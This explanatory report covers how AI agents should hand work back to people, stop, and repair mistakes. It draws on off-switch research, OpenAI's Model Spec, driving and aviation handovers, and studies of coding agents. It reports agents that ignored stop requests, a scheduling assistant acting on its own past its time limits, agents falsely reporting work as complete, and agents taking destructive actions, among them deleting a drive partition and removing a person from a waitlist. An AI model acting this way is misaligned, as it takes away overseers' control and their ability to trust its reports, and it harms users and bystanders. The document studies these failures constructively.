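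A second objection applies even if the agent has no faults and the person never reasons badly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

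| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, because nothing gets deleted | +5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The two do better, with an average of 1.75, if the agent runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. The best joint plan therefore has the agent bypass the person half the time, even though both want the same result.

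If the agent could say which code it has, the person could run it only when it matched the computer, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that can tell the person everything it has observed can leave the decision to them. This is a good argument for letting agents object. An agent that stops and then explains the 5 pm labels has less reason to act on that knowledge alone. Partial communication is less reliable, however, and sometimes makes the agent defer less.

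Their model also assumes that waiting has no downside, and they cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original result depends on this assumption. For the 99% confident agent, waiting gains only 10 minutes, so a half-hour delay would make sending the emails the better choice by its calculation. An owner who wants a dependable stop button shouldn't let the agent weigh each press against the value of the work.

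*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) suggests avoiding that weighing by giving an agent separate rewards in strict order of priority. The agent would consider its task only after satisfying the safety rules, so a very valuable merge could never outweigh a stop command. The paper proves that no single reward for an agent to maximise can meet all five of its conditions for corrigibility (letting people correct the agent or switch it off) across a broad class of situations.

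### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers' published rules also give stopping priority over finishing the task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) forbids models to adopt goals such as "self-preservation, evading shutdown, or accumulating compute". It also requires an agent that delegates work to make sure its sub-agents respect "stop-work requests".

OpenAI's rules also require a "shutdown timer, beyond which the assistant ceases actions" until someone confirms what it may do next. Friday, the scheduling assistant that cancelled its group's research meeting, instead acted on its own when its time limits ran out.

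An agent may be halfway through a record when a timer runs out or its owner presses stop. OpenAI tells models to prepare for an abrupt shutdown before they do anything irreversible, for example by backing up the current state, testing the action without real effects and recording what they have done. This preparation makes it much safer to stop at once and gives the agent fewer reasons to ask for extra time.

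OpenAI wrote that an assistant "may politely push back" when a request seems to go against the user's interests, while respecting "the user's final decisions". This guidance is about requests in general, but it fits an agent that halts when told to stop, explains the problem with the labels once and leaves the owner to decide.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour, but the October version of the Spec says that the models in OpenAI's products don't yet fully follow it. In tests, some models have kept working after being told to stop.

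## Handing work to a person who has not been watching

In conversation, the next speaker has usually heard everything so far and has often started planning a reply before the other person finishes. But when the agent hands back an unfinished merge, the owner of the customer lists has spent the last 40 minutes serving customers. They can start typing at once, but they don't know which address rule the agent chose, which records follow it or whether anything is still running. An agent is also likely to hand back work when something has gone wrong, so the owner may get it at its hardest point.

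### Why reliable automation leaves people less ready

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in process industries, where machines ran the plant and human operators watched them and took over in emergencies. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement makes operators worse at the tasks left to them.

Part of the trouble is that operators get out of practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may overshoot too. Yet an operator who has to take over is probably facing an unusual fault, which requires more skill than normal.

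People also lose track of the current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to work out what was likely to happen next and what they would have to do about it, rather than to memorise readings. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act without that preparation.

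Telling people to watch more closely doesn't help much. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An agent does much the same when it works around a locked file, then a missing column, and then gets stuck. The owner learns of these problems only once the agent is stuck, so the agent should list the workarounds it used.

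Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and industrial experience and did not run an experiment. Her final irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. If an agent completes 50 merges without trouble, its owner will have had no practice at stepping in when the 51st goes wrong.

### How long drivers take to respond

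Research on automated driving has often measured how people take over control. In a car with level 3 automation, the driver may read or watch a film while the car drives itself and monitors the road. When the car can't handle a situation, it uses a sound, message or vibration to tell the driver to resume control. This signal is called a takeover request. With level 2 automation, the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

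*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

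Some of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives the clearest evidence of what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

| Difference between the conditions | Effect on the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver has more time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| The driver is using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| The driver is doing a hands-free visual task | 0.29 seconds longer |
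| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| The request includes a sound instead of being only visual | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The figure for sound is based on five or fewer experiments. The effect of available time shows that drivers don't always respond as fast as they can. When they have time, they may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a quick response may mean that the driver felt rushed.

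Zhang and colleagues measured how fast people took over, not how well they drove afterwards. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded.

Average takeover times also hide the slowest people. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment with 87 drivers in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. Drivers did activities such as reading a magazine, playing Tetris on a phone or drinking water until the car asked them to take over. Average times were about 3 to 5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds. Some drivers took longer than the 10 seconds that regulations for this kind of system allow, and even putting the lid back on a pen could delay them.

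### Hands on the wheel

A driver can take hold of the wheel well before understanding the traffic. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator and timed each step of the takeover. After a very distracting activity, 90% of drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet on the controls within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have glanced at a mirror and the speedometer. Many therefore took control before they had checked what was behind them or how fast they were going.

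Even drivers whose only job was to monitor the automation reacted later than those driving by hand. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a more recent simulator study, also found that drivers supervising automation started responding to hazards later.

In the British experiment, drivers rarely checked their mirrors after a request to take over, and many took over while still using their phones. That may be why some of the fastest takeovers were so quick.

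*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object. The researchers concluded that drivers had to both see the threat and understand that they needed to act.

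The owner could make a similar mistake on seeing a screen full of wrong addresses. If the agent has corrected its own errors before, the owner may assume it is about to correct these. The agent needs to say plainly that it has stopped and will not fix them.

### Leaving enough time

A request can also come too late for the person to act on it. In the real-car tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another gave 0.47 seconds. Both times are much shorter than the average takeover time.

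*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and concludes that no fixed warning time suits every driver and situation. It proposes predicting how long the driver will need to take over and adding a buffer. In the studies it compares, the recommended warning left an average of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. However, drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Researchers don't yet know how large the buffer should be in different situations.

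The timings in seconds don't apply to a customer list, but an agent could use the same calculation. Suppose the emails must go out by 6 pm, and the owner usually takes 30 minutes to notice a message and would need 10 to check the doubtful addresses. A request at 5:50 would come too late for the owner to decide. A request at 5:20 would leave no spare time, and one at 4:45 would leave 35 minutes in case the shop is busy or the problem is harder than the agent expected.

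An agent also has an advantage over a car on a motorway, because it can usually stop and wait. It can hold the emails and leave the merged list alone while the owner reads and thinks before acting. Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to shut the process down automatically when doing so is easy and cheap, though she noted that some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't simply stop.

### Making clear who is in control

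The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that numerous accidents happened because pilots, particularly students and instructors, misunderstood which of them was flying. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a three-step spoken exchange. The instructor tells the student, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls." The instructor should also look to see that the student has hold of the controls.

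The student's answer shows that the student received the message, and the instructor's repetition confirms that both now agree. A student giving the controls back keeps flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls." Airlines and corporate operators typically use similar procedures, according to the magazine Aviation Safety. The FAA calls its procedure proven, but its circular gives no figures on accidents prevented.

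The exchange guards against two errors that could also occur with the customer lists. Both parties may give up control, as when customers reply to the emails and the owner and the agent each think the other is dealing with them. Or both may keep control, as when the owner corrects the merged list in a spreadsheet while the agent overwrites it with its own version.

The owner could do their part of the exchange by pressing a button marked "I'll take over." Until then, the agent should keep looking after the work, as the student keeps flying. For the customer lists, it should hold unsent emails and collect replies. After the owner presses the button, the agent should confirm what it has stopped doing.

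In the British driving study, having to declare readiness may have changed what drivers did. At UCL, drivers got control as soon as they pressed a pedal or turned the wheel. At Loughborough, they had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control. At UCL, 12.1% of drivers fully stopped the phone game and put it away, compared with 82.6% at Loughborough. For a film on a mounted phone, the figures were 15.5% and 43.5%. But results for the other activities were similar at both sites, the sites used different simulators, and Loughborough tested only 24 of the 87 drivers. An experiment that varied only the spoken confirmation would be a better test.

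### What hospitals added

Knowing who is in control isn't enough if the person taking over can't see what has happened. Two pilots share a cockpit and can read the same instruments, but a doctor starting a night shift has missed the patients' whole day. I-PASS, a programme for hospital shift changes, gives doctors a set order for passing on what they know:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
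- **Patient summary:** what has happened and what the current plan is.
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do, and when.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the incoming doctor sums up what they have heard and asks questions.

In 2014, Starmer and colleagues reported the results of introducing I-PASS for trainee doctors on children's wards in nine hospitals. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took about as long as before.

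The researchers compared each hospital before and after the change, with no randomly assigned control group, so other improvements over the same period could explain part of the fall. That is less likely because harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if patients were about as sick in both periods. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals.

The programme also included training, observation with feedback and a campaign to keep doctors using it. The study supports the whole package but can't show how much a checklist would achieve alone. An agent that used only the headings might get much less benefit.

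### A handover message for the customer lists

An agent's message has to establish who has control, as the cockpit exchange does, and explain the situation, as the hospital summary does, to someone who may read it on a phone between customers. It needs seven pieces of information.

| What the message should include | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Why control is passing | The owner assumes the agent has finished, or will fix the problem itself |
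| The present state of the work | The owner has to reconstruct it from the log |
| What nobody can undo | The owner makes a plan that depends on undoing it |
| What is still running | The owner's changes collide with work already under way |
| The decision the owner has to make | The owner understands the problem but does nothing |
| The deadline | The owner leaves it until the choice has gone |
| What happens if nobody answers | The owner wrongly believes that waiting is safe, or that it isn't |

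The agent should report the state of the work as conclusions, like those that the operators Bainbridge described formed before a shift. "The lists disagreed about 40 customers" is more useful than a record of 40 comparisons, though the owner should be able to open that record.

Suppose the owner approved the emails and the agent has sent the first 50. Six customers have replied that their new address is wrong. The agent might write:

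> Please take over checking the customer addresses and decide by 5 pm whether tomorrow's delivery labels should use the support desk's old list or the merged one. I've stopped because six customers told me their new address is wrong. In all six cases, the support desk's list and the shop's list disagreed, and I used the shop's address. The lists also disagreed about 34 other customers, and I can't tell from the files which addresses are right. The merge is complete, and I still have your original files. I've sent 50 of the 312 emails and can't take them back. The mail service is still trying to deliver three of those, and I can't stop it. The other 262 are on hold. If you don't answer by 5 pm, the support desk will use its old list, as it did today, and the emails will stay on hold. I'll keep collecting customers' replies until you press "I'll take over".

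When the owner presses the button, the agent could reply, "You have the addresses now. I've stopped collecting replies, and I won't change either list unless you ask me to." Pressing a button doesn't show that the owner has understood, but separate buttons for the old list and the merged one would at least show which list the owner has chosen for the labels. This is a weak substitute for the doctor's spoken summary, but it takes only a second.

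The request comes first because it tells the owner what kind of problem to think about. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, with 45 people who watched videos of a moving car. Some cues indicated whether the coming task would be a change of lane or speed, while others only warned that a task was coming. People responded about 40 milliseconds faster after the specific cues. The advantage was 50 milliseconds when the task followed immediately and 37 when another task interrupted them first. Such small laboratory differences can't show how much an owner would gain from a clear first line, but they suggest that an interruption weakens the benefit. The message should therefore stay on the screen in case a customer walks in while the owner is reading.

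The last paragraph of the message tells the owner what the agent will do if there is no answer. The takeover request in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study in which some drivers were allowed to sleep, was less complete. A voice asked the driver to take over and said that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A warning tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five, and then the car came to a standstill. The deadline was clear and stopping was fairly safe, but the voice didn't say that the car would stop, so a driver who had just woken up might have thought it would carry on with nobody steering.

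### What ordinary users lack

Pilots learn the exchange of controls early in their training, and the FAA advises instructors to go over it before each flight. Doctors on a ward know when the shift will change and set aside time for the handover. Both are trained to do the work they receive. The owner, by contrast, may get a handover at any moment, without knowing the procedure, and may never have merged two lists by hand.

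Even a short instruction can be unclear to someone without that training. Drivers in the British study were told to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe to do so", and the researchers thought this vague wording had probably given drivers different ideas of a safe takeover. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study, ordinary users of driving automation also describe being surprised. One said of an early experience, "it threw me off because I wasn't paying attention." Another described listening to music or being on a phone call, then hearing a beep, after which the car "just tells you to take over".

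An agent therefore can't rely on a set phrase like "You have the flight controls" unless it also explains what the owner is taking on. It should also ask for something the owner can do. The owner can phone 34 customers, but probably can't repair a faulty matching program. If the remaining work needs skills the owner doesn't have, the agent should say so and suggest who could help, or offer to restore the original lists.

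Practice would probably help. Drivers in the meta-analysis responded one second faster the second time, and Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The owner could similarly settle the first few conflicting addresses in every merge, to learn what a conflict looks like and how the agent has been handling them. This would take a few minutes even when nothing is wrong. Few shop owners would accept a training course for software they bought to save time, so a good handover depends mostly on the message and on the agent's ability to answer questions afterward.

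## Correcting mistakes in words and in actions

A handover message can be wrong. The agent may have miscounted the doubtful addresses, misunderstood which list the owner wanted, or emailed people it should have left out. In conversation, most mistakes are fixed within seconds, usually by the person who made them. An agent can correct its words in much the same way, but it can't correct an action just by saying something different.

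### Who notices a mistake and who fixes it

Repair in conversation requires someone to signal the trouble and someone to fix it. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) used recorded conversations to show that the same person can do both, or different people can do each.

| Who signals the trouble | Who fixes it | Example |
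|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | A speaker says "this year, I mean this quarter" |
| The listener | The speaker | Dan says that Al is here, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan answers "Well he was" |
| The speaker | The listener | A speaker can't remember Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan" |
| The listener | The listener | A speaker describes "playing around" in the gym, and the listener changes it to "fooling around" |

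The chances to signal trouble come in a regular order. The speaker can break off during the turn, or add a correction in the short space after it, as in "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo." The listener's main chance comes next, in the reply. If the listener doesn't mention the trouble, the speaker can still return to it in the following turn.

Listeners tend not to correct a speaker's mistake, even when they know the answer. In one recording, a boy playing water tag counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waits until he reaches ten before she questions the "eleven", and when he repeats the mistake, Nancy asks "Eleven?" He then says "seven" without either girl having told him the number. Listeners also often pause slightly after a mistaken turn, which gives the speaker one more chance to correct it.

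Speakers correct themselves most of the time because they get the first chance, usually succeed before the turn is over, and get another chance if the listener notices first. Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern in conversation a preference for self-correction, but they don't mean that speakers dislike being corrected. They describe self-correction as "vastly more common" but give no counts. The later recordings in 12 languages don't provide counts either, because the researchers included only trouble that a listener had signalled.

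People who are still learning seem to be an exception. Adults correct children more freely, though the evidence for this is passing observation and a limited number of recordings. An owner with an unfamiliar agent may be in a similar position to those adults, since leaving a mistake for the agent to fix works only if the agent can find it.

Giving the agent the first chance to correct itself still makes sense, because it can check its work while the owner is busy in the shop. Before applying an address rule to 2,000 records, for example, it could try the rule on ten customers whose recent orders show where they live. But the owner has less reason to wait than a listener does. A listener waits only a second or two for the end of a sentence, while an owner who spots a wrong address at record 200 and waits for the final report may let the agent repeat the mistake in the other 1,800.

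The owner may also just point to a problem, as Nancy did when she asked, "312 changes?" A speaker can answer by confirming what they said, but the agent should count the changes again before confirming the number.

### When a reply reveals a misunderstanding

Listeners sometimes think they have understood when they haven't. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) analyses what happens next. In one recording, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters, and she says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads."

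Schegloff calls this third-position repair, because it follows a question and an answer that revealed the misunderstanding. The speaker usually signals a problem, often with "no", then rejects the wrong meaning, and then gives the right one. The listener can now answer again.

In fourth-position repair, the listener notices and corrects their own misunderstanding. In one example, the director of civil defence telephones the manager of a truck yard, greets the person who answers as Phil, and asks about requests for trucks. The manager's son, who is also called Phil, has answered, and he thinks the greeting is meant for him until he hears the question about trucks. He then replies, "Oh you want my daddy." Schegloff found only a handful of examples, since few misunderstandings last that long.

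After these two positions, conversation has no regular place for catching a misunderstanding. The speakers will notice it only if the subject matters again, which may never happen.

A speaker can make a third-position repair only if the reply shows that the listener misunderstood, and how. If the agent answers a request with "Understood, starting now", the owner can't tell whether or how the agent misunderstood. If it answers "I'll email all 312 customers whose address changed", the owner can object, "No, I meant the ones who've moved, not the ones whose street name you respelled."

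A person may also notice a misunderstanding and let it go. In one telephone call, Betty asks whether Ann's husband, Bud, missed his golf. Ann thinks the question is about her and says that she can't go boating for a long time. Betty sympathises, then asks about Bud again as if for the first time. Schegloff points out that someone who lets a mistake pass in this way may seem to have accepted the wrong meaning. An owner might similarly ignore a small misreading in the agent's plan because correcting it seems too much trouble, so the agent can't treat every uncorrected detail as agreed.

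### A photocopier that could not detect confusion

Misunderstandings can last much longer when one party cannot detect them. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman filmed people using a photocopier for the first time, guided by a system that displayed instructions. Some worked in pairs, so they explained to each other what they thought was happening. Suchman compared everything the users said and did with the few actions the machine could detect.

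The machine could register a closed cover or a pressed button, but not what users said or even whether there was a page on the glass. Suchman compares this to viewing users "through a key-hole". The machine chose the next instruction by working back from the end of the job to find the first unfinished step. This could work very well. When one pair repeated a job with the document already in place, the machine skipped the instructions they no longer needed.

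The method failed when users made a mistake that the designers hadn't planned for. To copy from a bound document, one pair had to close a cover inside part of the copier, but they closed that whole part instead. This returned the machine to its starting state, so it displayed the instruction to open the part again. The users assumed that a change of display meant they had succeeded, so they entered a loop.

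In another session, users caught in the same loop kept telling each other "We did that", but the machine could detect only their actions. One pair escaped the loop when they repeated the steps and happened to find the right cover.

In conversation, repeating an instruction usually signals that the first attempt went wrong. The copier's repeated instructions carried no such signal, and users sometimes took them as a sign of progress. The machine couldn't detect the users' confusion, and the users didn't know they had made a mistake, so neither began to correct it.

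An agent can at least read a complaint, but it still works only from what the person types and what its tools return. If the owner corrects ten addresses in a spreadsheet without telling the agent, it may apply the same bad rule next month. The owner's view of the agent is also limited, so someone who sees "Merging records" for the third time may mistake it for progress, as the copier's users did. A message such as "I'm merging the records again because I used the wrong file the first time" would prevent that.

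### Corrections in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 coding-agent sessions that developers had made public, from 1,639 software projects, for episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's work or corrected it. GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass by the same model kept the 16,118 that the transcripts supported. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

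The breakdowns took seven main forms, and one episode could involve several.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | It turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | It added endless scrolling when the developer expected separate pages |
| Reported its own work falsely | 22.58% | It said that all ten parts of a task were complete, but the feature failed |
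| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | It added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.56% | It blamed outdated settings for errors in the code |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | It edited slides when the developer had only asked a question |
| Ran commands incorrectly | 2.87% | It used a command format that the system didn't accept |

The exchange about the slides closely resembled a third-position repair. The developer asked why slide 2 was in landscape format, and the agent took this as a complaint and changed the format. The developer replied, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape". In a conversation between two people, that reply would have settled the matter, but here somebody also had to change the slides back.

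Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes (9.33%). In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself without an objection in 2.99%.

The study can't establish that this pattern is the reverse of conversation, as it appears to be, because the researchers counted a mistake only if the developer pushed back. If an agent ran a test, found its own error and fixed it before the developer wrote anything, they would not have counted an episode. The 2.99% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents correct themselves. The study also doesn't show that the other 90.67% of episodes stayed unresolved, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works. To measure self-correction, researchers would have to find mistakes without relying on the developer's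 reaction, then check who fixed each one first.

When agents ran a command incorrectly and the log showed how the error was resolved, they had corrected it themselves about a fifth of the time. (The paper gives this as a share of all such errors, but that would exceed the study's total number of self-corrections.) A bad command usually produces an error message immediately, so the agent doesn't need a person to point out the problem. Tests and automatic checks could expose other mistakes in the same way.

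In the table's example of a false report, the developer had explicitly asked the agent to check that everything worked, but found the missing database column only by using the feature.

Breakdowns became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. Broken constraints were more common in command-line sessions (49.49% of episodes) than in code editors (32.26%), although the two settings involved different agents and different kinds of work.

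In 90.50% of episodes, the mistake only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. The model that assigned these labels matched the experts' judgement of severity only 64% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain. How easily damage could be reversed seems to depend on where it occurred. About three quarters of the easily reversed damage was in the code or the immediate task, whereas nine of the 11 hard-to-reverse cases affected the wider project or something outside it. Developers routinely keep old versions of their code, which makes many mistakes easier to undo than they would be in a shop's email account.

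### When the mistake is an action

Saying "Thursday, no, Friday" fully corrects a spoken mistake, but when an agent says, "I emailed the wrong customers," those customers still have the emails. Wang and colleagues observe that people can reverse an action only if it left intact whatever they need to reverse it.

In one case, Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing a single project's temporary files for a user when it ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition, a section of a disk that the computer treats as a separate drive. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Apologising and explaining exactly which command was wrong would not have brought the files back.

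In another case, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist. When asked to undo this, it said it couldn't restore the member's place. Admitting this was better than claiming success. But while the people who need to hear a correction in conversation are usually present, the member who lost the place had no connection with the agent or its user.

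Explanations can come too late in conversation as well. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* examines a rare case in which someone explained a misunderstanding only after the exchange was over. Unlike a fourth-position repair, the explanation did not prepare the way for a new reply. A late explanation from an agent may be more useful, because the effects of the agent's action can continue. If the gym's staff learn of the mistake before the class starts, they may still be able to give the member a place.

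### What to do after a harmful action

Some mistakes need very little attention. If the agent notices a wrong rule after two records and redoes them before anyone has used the list, a line in its final report is enough. When a mistake has affected other people or destroyed something, the cases above suggest five steps:

1. Stop the faulty work and anything that depends on it.
2. Tell the owner what happened, whom it affects and what is still uncertain.
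3. Preserve the logs and a copy of the current files.
4. Propose a way to undo the damage, and say what it can't restore.
5. Get approval first if the undo is itself risky.

An agent that notices it has made a mistake should first stop, because further work can make recovery harder. For example, deleted files can sometimes be recovered until new data overwrites them, so even installing a recovery program on the same drive could destroy the files the user wants to save.

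After a mistake, the agent should tell the owner before it attempts a major repair, because it has just shown poor judgement about the same system. Tang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent was helping to set up passwordless logins and changed the settings of the service that held the users' accounts, which destroyed existing data. A later change would have deleted the accounts again. The developer finally told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a safe recovery.

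A copy of the current state protects against a bad undo. Suppose the staff have added 30 phone numbers to the merged list since the agent finished it. Restoring the original files would fix the addresses but erase the phone numbers, unless the agent had saved the merged list first. The gym also needs the logs, because it can't restore someone's place in the queue without knowing who lost it and where they were.

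Whether an undo needs approval depends on what it could damage. The agent can safely build a corrected list in a new file without asking. It should ask before replacing a list that other people are using, and before emailing a correction, because it can't recall that message either. Putting the member back on the waitlist could push someone else down, so the gym would have to decide, even if the user approved.

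After emailing 50 customers, the agent might write:

> I've emailed 12 customers about a change of address that was wrong. I kept the older address for 40 people, and those 12 were in the first batch of 50. I've stopped sending and saved both lists and the email log. I'm correcting the 40 addresses in a new copy, so nothing you're using will change. I'd also like to email the 12 a correction, which I couldn't undo. Shall I send it, or would you rather phone them? Their names and numbers are below.

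The agent could add an apology, but the owner needs the 12 names more.

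## What records of use and failure show

The customer lists are an invented example, simple enough to follow at every step. Logs of real work, users' complaints and accident reports are messier, but they can show how often agents stop to ask and how often people interrupt them. Researchers can also use them to check whether ideas from conversation explain what goes wrong.

### Stops and interruptions in ordinary use

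Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a detailed picture of why work stops. The company used Claude to sort the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions by Claude Code users and 500,000 turns that the agent had completed. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts. These were the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
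|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
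| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11% of the agent's stops were to request approval. It stopped far more often so that the person could choose an approach or supply information.

People interrupted the agent almost as often to stop it as to tell it something. Slowness, having had enough help and wanting to take the next step accounted for 31% of interruptions, and missing context and corrections for 32%. An agent that treated every interruption as new information would misread many of them. Zou and colleagues' benchmark includes only interruptions that add to or change the task, so it omits a large share of those agents have to handle. Some of the people who found the agent slow or stuck may also have interrupted one that was working normally but didn't show it.

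People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

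Other explanations fit the same figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue", so some people may have turned the prompts off because they were tired of clicking. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its findings the following February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked this way from the start.

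The data have other limits. Claude produced the classifications, and privacy restrictions kept the researchers from checking them against the sessions. Nearly all the sessions involved software, which people can test more easily than most other work. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people changing that setting to suit their preferences.

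In more recent Claude Code logs from outside Anthropic, people interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions up to September 2026 from developers who had agreed to make them public. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and people interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic had also found that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The two studies cover different users and may not have counted questions in the same way, so the difference doesn't show that the agent has become less likely to ask.

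In Baumann and colleagues' data, people usually waited for the agent's turn to end before objecting. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. One would expect this from conversation, where listeners tend to hold back a correction until the speaker has finished. But half the turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, so many ended before anyone could have interrupted.

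Closer human involvement may improve an agent's results. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 real software issues. Developers who worked through an issue in steps succeeded more often than those who handed it over all at once. The study was small, and the developers chose how to work. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and today's models may need less help.

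Another figure from Anthropic suggests that requiring agents to ask before every irreversible action would cause few interruptions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent following this rule would ask about once in every 125 actions, or less often if it put 312 emails into a single request. This is an average, and users of agents that do little except send messages would see far more questions.

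### Complaints about asking and stopping

Logs record what happened, but often not whether anyone minded. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for complaints that an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. A language model found 6,623 such reports and sorted them into 23 types, four of which concern when to ask and when to stop.

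| Failure | What the agent did | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Under-escalation | Took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking | 276 |
| Over-escalation | Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 |
| Idle running | Kept running without making progress | 1,017 |
| Premature stopping | Stopped before the task was complete | 301 |

Reddit users reported under-escalation 3.4 times as often as over-escalation, and idle running 3.4 times as often as premature stopping. Agents may not make these errors in the same proportions. To calculate a rate of under-escalation, researchers would need to know how many times an agent faced a decision it should have passed to its user, which the posts don't record. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a needless question that took a few seconds to answer. The language model used to identify failures also missed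 about a third of those that the researchers found when they labelled a sample by hand.

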